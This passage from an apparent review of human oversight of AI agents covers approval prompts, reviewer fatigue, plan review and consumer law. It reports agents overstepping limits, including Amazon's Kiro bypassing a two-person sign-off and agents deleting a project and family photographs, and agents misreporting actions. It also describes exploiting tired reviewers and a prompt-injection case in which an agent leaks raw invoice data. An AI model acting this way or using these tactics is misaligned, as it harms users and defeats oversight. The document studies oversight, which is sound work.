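The model's main limitation for everyday actions is that it counts only time. It assumes that the agent can redo any wrong step, which is true of cropping a photograph but not of emailing a client. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this and propose adding factors besides time, along with mandatory checks before high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent seems. The model is therefore more useful for deciding how far apart to space checks between commit points than for deciding whether to check at a commit point.

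### When the reviewer gets tired

Zhou and colleagues assume in their model that a user who checks a wrong result recognises it as wrong. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) drops that assumption and simulates a reviewer who gets worse at reviewing as requests accumulate.

Turan, an independent researcher, listed 125 things a coding agent might do, weighted towards hard cases, and labelled 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as actions to block. A language model, helped by some fixed rules, scored each action for risk from 0 to 100, and actions above a chosen threshold went to a reviewer. The penalty was 1 point for a false alarm, 5 for an action that ran without the approval it needed, and 50 for one that ran when it should have been blocked. With a perfect reviewer, sending almost everything for review gave the lowest penalty.

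The simulated reviewer is perfect only up to a capacity of C reviews. After ℓ reviews, the chance of catching a dangerous action is

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C)).

With C = 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action up to the 25th request, half of them by the 50th, and a fifth from the 65th on. This share is the d in the cost rule, and it now falls as the number of prompts grows. "Dangerous" covers both actions that needed approval and actions that should be blocked.

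| Reviews before fatigue sets in | Safest share of actions to review | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through if all are reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In all three cases, reviewing everything was less safe than reviewing about two-thirds. Turan acknowledges that this result follows from assuming that reviewers tire in this way, and that nobody has fitted the curve to real people. Still, the simulation shows that an ordinary-looking fatigue curve is enough to make extra prompts harmful, even if the time spent answering them is ignored.

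The 64% and 72% figures are not general targets. Of the 125 actions, 83 (66%) were dangerous, which may be why the safest share to review was so close to two-thirds. An agent that mostly reads calendars and edits drafts takes a far smaller proportion of risky steps, so the best share to review would presumably be much smaller too.

Turan also tested whether reviewers agree on what is risky, using three language models playing cautious, pragmatic and compliance-strict reviewers. They labelled the same 125 actions, and their agreement was moderate, at 0.52 on Fleiss' kappa, which extends the 0-to-1 scale of Cohen's kappa to more than two raters. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 of the actions safe and the cautious one only 45. This is weak evidence about people, because models told to have different attitudes to risk can be expected to disagree. Still, people plausibly differ over, say, whether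 an agent may install a software package unasked. If so, a product with one fixed threshold would irritate some of them and alarm others.

An attacker could exploit a tired reviewer by hiding one malicious action among many harmless ones. In the simulation, with a capacity of 25, a policy that sent 88% of routine actions for review let the malicious one through 40% of the time after 50 harmless actions. A policy that sent 26% started letting it through only after about 100.

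### Forms of friction and what they demand

Designers can choose how to interrupt the user as well as when. Types of interruption differ in what the user has to do and in which mistakes they can catch.

| Form | What it demands | Mistakes it suits | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| A click | A second of attention | Steps the user never wanted at all | The click becomes a habit |
| A preview | Reading | A wrong recipient, amount or date | People skim, or the detail is missing |
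| Typing a name | Effort and a pause | Acting on the wrong item | People copy the name from the card |
| A delay | Being there while it runs | Mistakes people spot straight after acting | Nobody is watching |
| A second person | Someone else's time | Mistakes the first person can't see | Each relies on the other |

By the same cost rule, a more demanding form is worth using when p × (the rise in d) × L exceeds the extra cost. Suppose a full preview raises the catch rate from 0.5 to 0.7 compared with a click, and takes another $0.30 of the user's time. For the client email, the preview saves an average of 0.02 × 0.2 × $500 = $2.00, so it is worth using. For a mistake that would cost $10, it saves only $0.04, which is less than the $0.30 of extra time, so a click is enough.

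Cloudscape Design System recommends typed confirmation for some irreversible actions. The "Allow" button stays disabled, and pressing Enter does nothing, until the user types the required phrase. This prevents approval by a stray keystroke but is less effective at catching a wrong target. If the card reads "Type staging-orders to delete it", a user who meant to delete a different database can copy the name without noticing. Asking which database the user wants to delete before showing the agent's choice would be a better test, because the user would have to answer from their own intention.

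Delays take the least effort from the user when nothing is wrong, but how much they protect depends on whether anyone is watching. Suppose the client email goes out after a 30-second delay, the user would catch 30% of mistakes in that time, and cancelling is free. The expected loss from a wrong email falls from $500 to $350. Asking first would still save $3.50, so the delay is a useful addition to asking, not a replacement for it.

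A second person can be the strongest check, but is usually the most expensive. If each of two people independently catches half of the mistakes, together they catch 75%. For the client email, the second reviewer is worth another $2.50, which would pay for only a few minutes of a colleague's time. The two checks are also rarely independent, because a colleague who knows that someone careful has already approved a request may barely look at it. The software also has to require a second approval for everyone, including agents like Amazon's Kiro, which bypassed a two-person sign-off.

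Products can also put friction in the wrong place. A product might ask users to type "CONFIRM" before archiving a newsletter but let the agent email a client after one click. Users then learn to treat typing the word as routine, and they take the same field less seriously when it appears above a permanent deletion.

### Asking first or undoing later

There is a good case for having agents ask before every external action. An application can't reliably tell in advance from a tool's label or the text of a command whether a step can be undone. A designer who leaves out the prompt is assuming that the step is harmless. If that assumption is wrong, the person harmed is often Dana or a stranger on a waitlist, neither of whom agreed to the risk. A simple rule is also easier to remember, since a user who knows that nothing leaves the conversation without a "yes" doesn't have to keep track of modes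 or old permissions.

Asking users to approve every step works only if they keep reading the prompts. If busy users stop reading, the constant requests make the most important prompts less effective. They also remove much of the reason for having an agent. One of Zhou and colleagues' participants said that someone who had to check every step would rather do the task unaided. Grouping requests can help by reducing interruptions, although users still have to make the same number of decisions. Cloudscape, for example, describes a dialog in which users go through several tools one at a time, allowing some and skipping others.

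Acting first and offering undo has the opposite strengths. The user doesn't have to respond to the steps that were right, which should be most of them, and judges an actual result instead of a forecast. It is easier to see that a paragraph reads badly than to predict it from the prompt "Shorten the introduction?" The experiments with YoloFS, in which undo also reduced interruptions, are consistent with this.

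But undo helps only if someone notices the mistake in time, and it can't reverse what other people have already read, heard or done. A mail service could hold an invitation for a minute before sending it, which would give a user at the screen time to cancel. If the agent works overnight, the hold would have to last until morning, which amounts to asking the user first.

Undo generally seems the better default for private changes that the user can reverse exactly, and asking seems better for messages to other people, payments and disclosures. But the better choice can differ between two uses of the same tool. Moving a meeting with one guest might have p = 0.05, L = $20, n = 0.8 and R = $1, in which case asking saves $0.12 and the agent should move it and show a receipt. If the meeting has twelve guests, L might be $120 and undoing the move might cost $40 of other people's time, so asking saves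 $1.40. An application therefore has to look at the inputs to the calendar tool before it decides whether to ask. Users can settle some of these cases in advance with standing rules, so that the agent neither asks nor decides for them.

### Two laws about marked steps

Lawmakers set some of the friction for purchases long before AI agents could shop. The European Union's *Directive 2011/83/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2011), usually called the Consumer Rights Directive, covers online orders that oblige a consumer to pay. Directly before the order, the trader must clearly show certain information, including the product's main features and total price. The order button must carry only the words "order with obligation to pay" or an equally unambiguous phrase. If the trader breaks this rule, the contract doesn't bind the consumer.

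In *Case C-249/21* (2022), the EU's Court of Justice ruled that only the words on the button count in judging whether its label is clear enough, so a price shown elsewhere on the page doesn't make up for a vague label. In a later case, an agency charged tenants a fee only if it successfully enforced their rights or sent the landlord a letter of formal notice. The button still had to mention payment, according to Inside Privacy's *CJEU clarifies online order buttons must indicate that the consumer is assuming an obligation to pay*.

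A browser agent can click a correctly labelled button that no person sees, and other agents order through an API without a button. In *Agentic AI and Consumer Protection*, Busch (2026) writes that it is unclear whether an agent can acknowledge the obligation to pay on the consumer's behalf or whether the consumer must confirm separately. Busch suggests making clear that an agent can give the acknowledgement, while perhaps requiring renewed human confirmation above a certain value or for certain kinds of product. This is close to the cost rule, with price in place of L. Price is a rough substitute, though, because a cheap ticket for the wrong day can ruin an expensive trip.

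The duty also falls on the seller, which may not control what the buyer sees. The UK kept its own version of the rule, and CMS's *AI shopping agents* explains that it applies to the retailer and not directly to the agent's provider. A provider might still commit an unfair commercial practice if its design prevents the retailer from complying.

EU law also provides an undo. Consumers have long had 14 days to withdraw from many online purchases. Since 19 June 2026, online sellers have also had to offer a prominent withdrawal function, according to K&L Gates' *New EU Withdrawal Button Requirement* (2026). Heywood's *EU withdrawal buttons required for consumer online contracts from June 19 2026* explains that the function has two stages, in which the consumer withdraws and then confirms. The law therefore adds friction to the undo too, presumably to prevent accidental withdrawals. The right has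 exceptions, including goods that spoil quickly, so it probably would not cover overpriced eggs bought by an agent.

The rules may change, because on 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act, together with a directive that would amend the Consumer Rights Directive. Parliament and the member states' governments have yet to take positions, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). One article would ban deceptive interface design by any trader with an online interface. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) say in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* that whether the proposal protects people who buy through AI agents still needs study.

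The American rule is less direct. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act is a 1999 model law that 49 of the 50 states have adopted, according to *From Chatbot to Checkout*, an analysis by the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank. The Act uses "electronic agent" for any automated means of acting without a person's review, which includes an ordinary online checkout. Under Section 10, a person who makes an error while dealing with someone else's electronic agent may escape the effect of the order if that agent gave no opportunity to prevent or correct the error. West Virginia enacted this section as *§39A-1-10. Effect of change or error*.

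The Act gives sellers a reason to provide a confirmation screen, though it doesn't require one. If a shop lets a customer review "12 dozen" before ordering, this section doesn't stop the shop from holding the customer to it. Sellers can't remove the protection for mistaken orders by contract, but it applies only if the customer, on learning of the error, promptly tells the seller and takes reasonable steps to return the goods or follow the seller's instructions. The customer must also not have used the goods or received any benefit from them.

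Customers have less protection when their own AI agent makes the mistake. The Act allows automated systems to form contracts without human review, and the drafters' comments treat an order from a person's programmed computer as that person's order. The comments also limit this part of section 10 to human errors, leaving a machine's errors to the parties' contract and the general law of mistake. FPF reads the section more broadly, as letting people avoid purchases that AI agents made for them if they had no chance to prevent or correct an error. The narrower reading fits the text better, since the section refers to an error "made by the individual". A journalist who asked for prices and got a delivery made no such error in dealing with the shop.

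Companies that offer purchasing agents have reason to prepare for either reading. FPF reports that these companies use confirmation prompts, alerts and limits on the size of purchases. The limits still work when the user has stopped reading the prompts and alerts.

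## Whether people catch a wrong action when asked to approve it

The value of a permission prompt depends on d, the chance that a user refuses a wrong action when asked to approve it. Anthropic published the largest direct measurement of d in August 2026, when it announced that its coding agent, Claude Code, would stop asking most subscribers to approve each action.

### One dangerous command per session

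Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes the experiment, for which the company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to take part in a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Each worked in a purpose-built test environment and answered the agent's permission prompts. Partway through the session, the experimenters replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no harm.

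Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automated review, in which a model decides whether an action may run, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), and its rate did not change with session length. If users refused as rarely as the testers did, asking them to approve the email to a client would lose most of its value.

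The testers caught only six commands that the automated review missed. The review blocked 937 commands, including 800 that testers approved, so using both checks would have raised the total to 943.

The design's strengths are that it recorded decisions instead of asking people how careful they were, and that it hid one dangerous prompt among many ordinary ones, which is closer to normal use than a test with many dangerous prompts. The results show that people working through prompts often approve a command even when the danger is visible in the text.

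It can't show how often developers do this on their own projects. The testers had no files of their own at risk, and some may have assumed, correctly, that nothing in a test environment mattered. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 30.8% of practitioners said they were more careful with permission requests at work than on personal projects. But knowing that someone was evaluating them could also have made testers more careful than usual.

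The fall from 17% to 5% may also be only partly due to fatigue. Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the position of the dangerous prompt at random. If it didn't, the testers who saw it after 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

The commands were also technical, so 13.6% isn't an estimate for email, calendars or shopping. Someone who can't interpret a shell command may still spot the wrong recipient on an email card. But in Yan's 113-person comparison of permission designs, which simulated a day of email, calendar and travel tasks, people explicitly approved most of the overreach, according to Salerno and colleagues' summary.

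Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since the experiment supported a product change it announced in the same article. The comparison covers only dangerous commands. A system that blocked everything would catch 100% of them, so the 89% means little without the rate at which automated review blocked harmless commands in the same sessions. The lack of that rate affects the case for automated review more than the finding about people, because the testers' 13.6% doesn't depend on it.

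### Approved prompts and rejected plans

Claude Code's users approve 97% of its permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval. Anthropic thinks the high approval rate suggests that many people click through prompts by reflex, and the rejected plans suggest that they look more carefully at some requests than at others.

Careful people could also produce a 97% approval rate. Let q be the share of prompts about actions the user doesn't want, and f the chance that the user refuses a wanted action. The share of prompts refused is then

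q × d + (1 − q) × f.

If reviewers never refuse a correct action (f = 0), a 3% refusal rate could come from a perfect reviewer when 3% of actions are wrong, or from a reviewer who catches only 15% of wrong actions when 20% are wrong. The approval rate is therefore a poor measure of d, the share of wrong actions caught. Most refusals are probably for reasons other than danger, such as preferring a different approach. If users refused only dangerous commands and caught 13.6% of them, a 3% refusal rate would mean that 22% of all prompts were dangerous, which is hard to believe.

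Plans differ from prompts in how much they contain. Suppose a plan involves 16 separate choices and the user objects to each with a probability of 3%, the same rate as for single prompts. The chance of at least one objection is

1 − 0.97¹⁶ ≈ 0.39.

If a user objects to 3% of individual choices and a plan contains 16 independent choices, the user will reject about 39% of plans without reading any choice more closely. The 16 is an invented figure and real choices aren't independent, but the gap between 3% and 39% doesn't by itself show closer reading. Many of a plan's choices are also matters of taste, and a user who rejects a plan may only want it revised, which is easy before the agent has built anything.

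Interviews suggest that many people don't read plans closely. Felder, Cena and Chen (2026) interviewed ten software practitioners for *Waypoint*, and six described skimming plans, limiting the time they spent on them or passing them through. Five had accepted plans they didn't fully understand, often because they could reverse the work or expected to check the result instead. One spent less than five minutes on a plan and then inspected the resulting code line by line. Another said that reading a section they had skipped would have saved 30 minutes during deployment. Rejection rates also vary by product. Felder and colleagues cite a coding system called HULA, whose users approved 82% of its plans.

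He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) report a more discouraging result in *Plan-Then-Execute*. They gave 248 people an agent that planned and carried out six simulated everyday tasks, including exchanging currency, paying a credit card bill and booking flights. Three of its plans were sound and three were flawed. Participants said whether they trusted each plan to produce a correct outcome. Among the 127 who couldn't edit the plans, trust averaged 87% for both the flawed and the sound plans.

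Some of that trust was reasonable, because the flawed credit card plan still led to the right result in 78% of fully automatic runs. The currency plan is a clearer test, because it never led to the right result unless someone had edited it. It put two transactions into one step, and the agent missed one of them. Only 11% of one group and 20% of the other distrusted the plan.

Of the 121 people who could edit plans, 104 changed at least one. Their edits improved the currency plan but made the three sound plans worse, and average quality fell slightly. People may change or reject many plans without finding what is wrong with them. These participants were crowd workers on simulated tasks, and developers probably know more about their own projects. Still, the number of choices in a plan and differences of taste seem to explain the 39% better than careful reading does.

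### Reviewers who see more of an agent's work

Habits may also change over months, which a single session can't show, but software projects keep the records needed to check this. On GitHub, reviewers can approve a pull request (a proposed change to a project's code), comment on it or ask for changes.

In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 400 people who each reviewed at least ten pull requests written by AI agents, mostly in the first half of 2025. Across 11,429 reviews, the approval rate rose from 27.9% in the earliest tenth of reviewers' experience to 42.4% in the latest. Comparing the earlier and later halves of each reviewer's history gives a smaller rise, from 30.1% to 36.8%. Comments on specific lines of code fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. Approval rates rose for 52% of reviewers and fell for 28%.

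To check whether reviewers had become more lenient in general, the researchers collected reviews of human-written pull requests from the same projects. In January, reviewers approved 37.8% of these and 30.7% of the agents' pull requests. By June, approval of human-written pull requests had fallen to 29.1%, about 10 points below the rate for agents. The comparison uses monthly totals and doesn't follow the same individuals, but it suggests that general leniency is unlikely to explain the rise in approval of agents' pull requests.

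The researchers can't rule out that the agents improved. The companies released updates to them during the study period, and the researchers had no measure of code quality, which they call a crucial limitation. Approval was more closely related to a reviewer's experience than to the calendar date, which counts against a steady improvement in the agents. But each reviewer gains experience as time passes, and reviewers may also have learned which jobs to give an agent.

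Yu, Jia and colleagues consider habituation the best fit because people who had merely gained justified trust would have kept inspecting as closely. The drop in comments is weaker evidence for habituation than this suggests, because better code also gives reviewers less to comment on. A follow-up on the same data, *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026), again found rising approval, but the comments people did write hadn't become less specific or less likely to ask for a change. They averaged 17.6 words at the start and 17.5 at the end. Reviewers may have read some pull requests as closely as ever and approved others with little scrutiny, or fewer pull requests may have had problems.

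### Prompts switched off and prompts that hid the effect

Zhong and colleagues found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of their 290 reports of coding agents misusing files. In 80 of the reports, the user had let the agent act without asking for approval. In 31, the agent's approval prompts showed a command but not what it would do to the files. A few reports fall into both groups.

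The 80 reports show that people switch approval prompts off, which Zhong and colleagues attribute to the hundreds that can appear in one session. In one case, a Cursor user disabled delete protection so that the agent could delete duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. Because no prompts appeared in these cases, the reports don't show whether people misread them. They also don't show how much riskier it is to work without prompts. Anthropic says that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses prompts, so such sessions would make up a good share of any collection of accidents even if they were no riskier than others.

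In the other group, careful reading might not have helped. One prompt asked only to run "python3 setup.py", a script that could contain anything, so a user could study the command and still miss a serious danger. Another, from Codex, displayed a dense one-line script that could worry a user needlessly, since its only lasting effect was to replace one word in one file.

Anthropic's testers failed differently, since most of them approved the action even though the danger was visible in the text. Public reports probably undercount that kind of failure, because someone who approved a plainly worded deletion has less reason to complain publicly about the agent.

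### What security warnings did to attention

Security researchers have found that people respond less to a warning each time they see it, an effect they call habituation. In one brain-scan study, the response had weakened by the second showing and kept falling with each repetition, according to *Revisiting the Design Agenda for Privacy Notices and Security Warnings* (2023). *Misinformation Warning Labels* (2021) explains that habituation also carries over to new notices that look similar. So if an agent uses the same approval card for running a test and for emailing a client, approving dozens of tests may make people less attentive to the email.

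*A Meta-Study on Replication Papers in Usable Security & Privacy* (2026) reports that in 2019, Busse and colleagues repeated an earlier experiment on habituation to security warnings and did not reproduce its data. They added a financial incentive and used a different statistical test, so the failure doesn't refute the original result, but it may mean that habituation depends on what people stand to lose.

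Browser warnings are the main example of warnings that work. *Adapting Security Warnings to Counter Online Disinformation* (2020) cites a study in which 79% of participants heeded warnings that interrupted them before a page loaded, compared with 13% for warnings shown alongside the content. It also cites data on more than 25 million browser warnings to argue that modern designs work extremely well.

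A permission prompt interrupts people just as a full-page browser warning does, yet Anthropic's testers nearly always approved. The difference is probably that a browser shows such a warning only when it has detected a problem, whereas a coding agent may ask before every routine command. Clicking "Allow" is therefore right nearly every time, and each harmless prompt reinforces the habit.

Researchers have restored some attention by changing a warning's appearance or content each time it appears. According to *APOLLO* (2024), these "polymorphic" warnings resist habituation significantly better than fixed ones, but no browser or email program known to its authors used them against phishing. *SoK* (2022), a review of phishing research, says that varied warnings also lose their effect eventually.

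The same review describes an experiment by Petelka and colleagues in which people had to wait a few seconds before they could click a link in an email. The wait made them less likely to fall for phishing but slowed their work. For an agent that asks 100 times a day, a three-second wait would add five minutes a day, so the technique is better suited to a few serious actions than to every command.

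### Showing the effect instead of the command

A better approval prompt might show what an action would lead to. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested this with actions that look harmless in isolation. In its main example, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only the summary totals. A note from a vendor contains hidden instructions, and the agent copies the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, then asks to send it to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so the user can't tell from the request that sending the file would break their rule.

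The researchers recruited 80 volunteers as reviewers and assigned 20 to each of four interfaces. Each reviewer decided on 12 requests, half of them unsafe, across email and calendars, shared documents, and purchasing. The last interface quoted the user's original restriction and described the combined effect of the earlier steps and the pending one, for example that the attachment came from raw invoice rows. Reviewers had to judge for themselves whether that was allowed.

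| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact inputs as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The inputs, the user's restriction and a log of every step | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

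Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Organising it around the consequence seems to have helped further, but the effect is uncertain. After statistical adjustment, unsafe approvals were 7.9 points lower than with the log (95% interval from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher). When a violation depended on a chain of earlier steps, reviewers approved 7 of 30 requests with either version.

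The extra reading would be worth it for a serious action. The last interface took 17 seconds longer than the short description, which costs about $0.14 at $30 an hour. If it raised the catch rate by the same 31 points for the email to a client, it would save about $3 on average.

That gain may shrink in ordinary use. Even with the short description, these reviewers refused 45% of unsafe requests, more than three times the rate among Anthropic's testers. The tasks differed, but these reviewers also had only 12 decisions to make and should have refused half of the requests. Hossain and colleagues expect habituation to become the main risk when violations are rare.

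The summary also has to be right. In a separate test, the software that tracks where data came from flagged 107 of 120 violations, and a reviewer would get no help with the 13 it missed. Nobody has yet tested whether people notice when such a summary is wrong. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested a new way of presenting an agent's steps and found that clearer displays can make people more confident without making them more accurate.

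Shell commands are a harder case. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe a command that clears out old build files and rebuilds a program. The prompt would be identical in two projects, but in one the command deletes only temporary files, and in the other it deletes the source code because of a line in a separate file.

Wu and colleagues built 102 dangerous tasks and paired each with a harmless one that had the same request and command. A model, not a person, decided whether to approve each command. When it read only the conversation and the command, it blocked 61.8% of the harmless tasks. When it also got a report of what the command had done in a sealed copy of the project, it blocked 84.3% of the dangerous tasks and 1.0% of the harmless ones. A person who sees only the command couldn't tell the paired tasks apart either, however attentive they are, unless they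 opened the files it uses.

Predicted effects were less useful than observed ones. With predictions, the model allowed little harm but still blocked 61.8% of the harmless twins. Claude Code can explain a command and its risk on request without running it, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). That should help someone who can't interpret the command, but the explanation is also a prediction and may miss what a script does in a particular project.

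### Fewer prompts, stronger warnings and better plans

The falling catch rate in Anthropic's experiment suggests that asking for approval less often would help, but perhaps not by much, because testers refused only about 17% of dangerous commands even early in a session. The simulated reviewer in Turan's model catches everything until fatigue sets in, so the model overstates how much cutting prompts would help with reviewers like these testers. But the testers may have brought habits from earlier work, and if so, a product that had always asked rarely might do better.

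Reducing the number of prompts should help more if the remaining ones concern actions that people already take seriously. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 76.6% of respondents said they look more carefully at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6% said the same of unexpected requests. But 20.6% said they approve by default, and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. Removing a prompt also leaves more mistakes to catch in the finished work, and *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) found that people miss silent defects there too.

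In *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), 303 people worked with agents that an attacker had secretly compromised, and only 8.6% noticed the attack. Security warnings often increased people's trust in the agent, apparently because a warning made it seem more open about its work. Li and colleagues concluded that an effective warning has to interrupt the task and be easy to verify. A card that shows the recipient's full address is easier to verify than a general caution about sharing data.

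Reviewing a whole plan replaces many small decisions with one larger one, but people need help finding the parts that matter. Felder and colleagues built a system, also called Waypoint, that splits a coding agent's plan into separate, editable parts. Users can see the agent's assumptions, challenge them, and add tests that the finished work must pass. Sixteen developers used both Waypoint and the ordinary plan modes of Claude Code or Codex. With Waypoint, more of their changes were about what the software should do and how to verify it, and fewer were about how the plan was presented. They said they felt more in control, but they took longer.

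The study measured what people changed, not whether they found planted mistakes, so it doesn't show whether they would have caught a flaw like the one in the currency plan. Some flaws can't be found by reading a plan. A practitioner interviewed by Felder and colleagues described a plan that relied on a connection the company's network didn't allow. The restriction was recorded deep in another team's wiki, and neither the plan nor the agent had accounted for it.

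## Whether people notice actions they were not asked about

With a permission prompt, the user can at least see that the agent is about to act. Agents also act without one, because the user has switched prompts off, an earlier permission covers the step, or the agent didn't treat the step as needing approval. The user then has to notice the action on their own. Some people have found out only when the person affected called them.

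### A question that nobody heard

In May 2018 a couple in Portland, Oregon, got a phone call telling them to unplug their Amazon Alexa devices because someone was hacking them. The caller, one of the husband's employees in Seattle, had received a recording of a private conversation in their home. The husband didn't believe it until the employee mentioned that the conversation was about hardwood floors. KIRO 7, a Seattle television station, reported the story and named the wife only as Danielle.

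According to Amazon's statement, which Pullen (2018) reprinted in Fortune, the couple's Echo speaker woke at a word that sounded like "Alexa" and interpreted some of the talk that followed as a request to send a message. It asked "To whom?" and matched more of the conversation to a name in the contact list. It then said that name, added "right?", and interpreted more background talk as "right".

By this account, the speaker played two questions aloud before it sent anything. Danielle told KIRO 7 that it gave her no audible warning. Both could be true, because the family had devices in every room and the one that played the questions may have been too quiet or too far away for her to hear. A log showing that the speaker played the questions would not show whether anyone heard them.

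Wang and colleagues list this case among those in which nothing in the exchange signalled that anything had happened. If Amazon is right, there was a signal but no one noticed it, which calls for a different remedy. A third spoken question would probably have failed too, because the smart speaker had already misinterpreted the same conversation four times. A confirmation that Danielle had to tap on her phone before the recording was sent wouldn't have depended on speech recognition.

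Amazon called the string of events unlikely, but that is less reassuring for a product in millions of homes. With invented numbers, a chance of one in a billion per device per day would produce such a case about every 20 days across 50 million devices. Amazon offered to turn off messaging on Danielle's devices and leave the heating and light controls working. That would have prevented another such message, but she wanted a refund.

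### Photographs lost in a clean-up

Claude Cowork is an Anthropic agent that can work with the files on a user's computer. A user asked it to organise their wife's desktop, and a folder holding about 15 years of family photographs disappeared. Wang and colleagues summarise the case from an AI Incident Database entry that lists the deletion as alleged. They write that the user couldn't see which files the agent was removing as it worked, but don't mention whether the family recovered the photographs.

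They think the agent misread an ordinary request, and that the user could have caught the error if the interface had given them the chance. That is plausible, but a scrolling list of files might not have been enough, because one folder is easy to miss among hundreds of names. The desktop also belonged to someone else, so the person supervising the agent may not have known which folders mattered.

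A deleted folder is also hard to notice afterwards, because nothing on a tidy desktop shows that it is missing. The pilots who failed to notice that an indication had disappeared in Sarter and Woods's simulator had a similar problem, although they were looking at the display. A family might not look for old photographs for months, and by then it could be too late to undo the deletion.

### Feeling vigilant and being vigilant

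People also miss problems in work they are actively checking. In *Looks Fine to Me*, 36 people with at least basic Python programming skills each used a coding agent to complete six short tasks. In two tasks, the agent's code was correct. In two, it contained an error that made an automatic check fail, with a comment explaining the problem. In the other two, it contained a silent defect, an error that the check didn't catch. The researchers had told participants that passing the check didn't guarantee correct code.

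Participants readily dealt with the visible failures but fixed only 28 of the 71 silent defects for which there were usable results (39%). After 34 of the 43 tasks in which they left the defect in place, they still rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. In the first round of tasks, average confidence was 4.30 when they had fixed the defect and 4.12 when they hadn't.

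Most of them did check something. The table shows how far their checks got.

| Stage reached | Tasks, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Checked more than the automatic test | 65 |
| Checked something specific to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect from that evidence | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed the remaining two defects in other ways. The largest loss came between the first two stages, where people reran the supplied example or asked the agent to check its own work. These checks often fail. In one task, for example, the agent's code added up a member's charges but ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. The code would give the right answer for both the supplied example and a test with a cancelled charge. Entering a charge and an equal refund would expose the error, because the balance should then be zero.

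*Looks Fine to Me* separates how careful people feel, what they visibly do and whether they catch the problem. Participants' confidence was a poor guide to whether they caught it. Their ratings of their own thoroughness were a somewhat better guide, but only when compared with the same person's other ratings. The 16 people who fixed one silent defect and missed the other rated themselves, on average, 0.93 points more thorough on the one they fixed. Someone who feels less thorough than usual may therefore have good reason to check again.

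An observer would have trouble telling who was being careful. The researchers recorded gaze with smart glasses and heart and breathing signals with a watch, but neither reliably distinguished the tasks in which people fixed the defect from those in which they didn't. Time spent did distinguish them, averaging 10.8 minutes when participants fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes when they didn't, though some of the extra time presumably went into the repair. Participants also spent a larger share of the successful tasks without typing, perhaps because they were reading or thinking.

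Programming skill helped. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, though these percentages are rough because there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

Participants improved from 28% in the first three tasks to 51% in the last three, after the researchers showed them their earlier results. One said that failing a task they thought they had done well made them suspect a trap. Most users of an agent, though, never get a list of what they missed. A visible failure may also make people more careful, but perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Only six people had a correct task in between, and across all the tasks, people did about equally well before and after a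 visible failure.

These figures measure missed defects, which are a different kind of failure from missed actions. Participants had asked the agent for code, could see its edits in the open file, and had to decide whether to hand the result over, so they knew there was something to inspect. Danielle had no reason to check whether her speaker had sent a message. However, some unrequested actions are easier to recognise than a subtle programming error. A user who opens the calendar can notice a meeting on the wrong day without running a test.

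### Failures that experienced users expect to miss

Mittal and colleagues asked about missed actions more directly in a survey of 73 experienced users. Each user read short scenarios for five of the 23 kinds of failure that the researchers had earlier drawn from Reddit, and rated each failure from 1 to 5 for how serious it was and how easy it would be to notice.

Across the 23 kinds of failure, those that people rated as more serious tended to be rated as harder to notice (Spearman's correlation of −0.61 between seriousness and noticeability, where −1 means the two rankings are exact opposites). People rated several kinds as both more serious and harder to notice than average, including taking a consequential step without asking, bypassing security controls and reporting actions that never happened.

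Participants rated how noticeable a failure would be after reading a scenario that described it, so these ratings don't show whether people would notice the failure in practice. People may also have rated some failures as serious partly because they seemed hidden, in which case the two ratings partly measure the same thing. With only 23 kinds of failure, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.3 to −0.8. Only 14 to 17 people rated each kind, so the ratings for any single kind are uncertain.

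Reports from personal experience are biased because people can report only the failures they noticed. Participants who had experienced a failure rated it as easier to notice than did participants who thought it plausible but had not experienced it. The first group may have learned what to look for, but anyone who had the same failure and missed it would have been in the second group.

People who notice an unrequested action may not recall it later without a prompt. Before showing any scenarios, Mittal and colleagues asked participants to describe a time when an agent had failed to meet their expectations. Only 36 of the 73 gave a specific case that counted as a failure of this kind, and their answers covered 14 of the 23 types. After reading the scenarios, participants between them reported having experienced all 23. A company that relies on users to report unrequested actions will therefore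 hear about only some of the ones they noticed.

### Watching an agent use a screen

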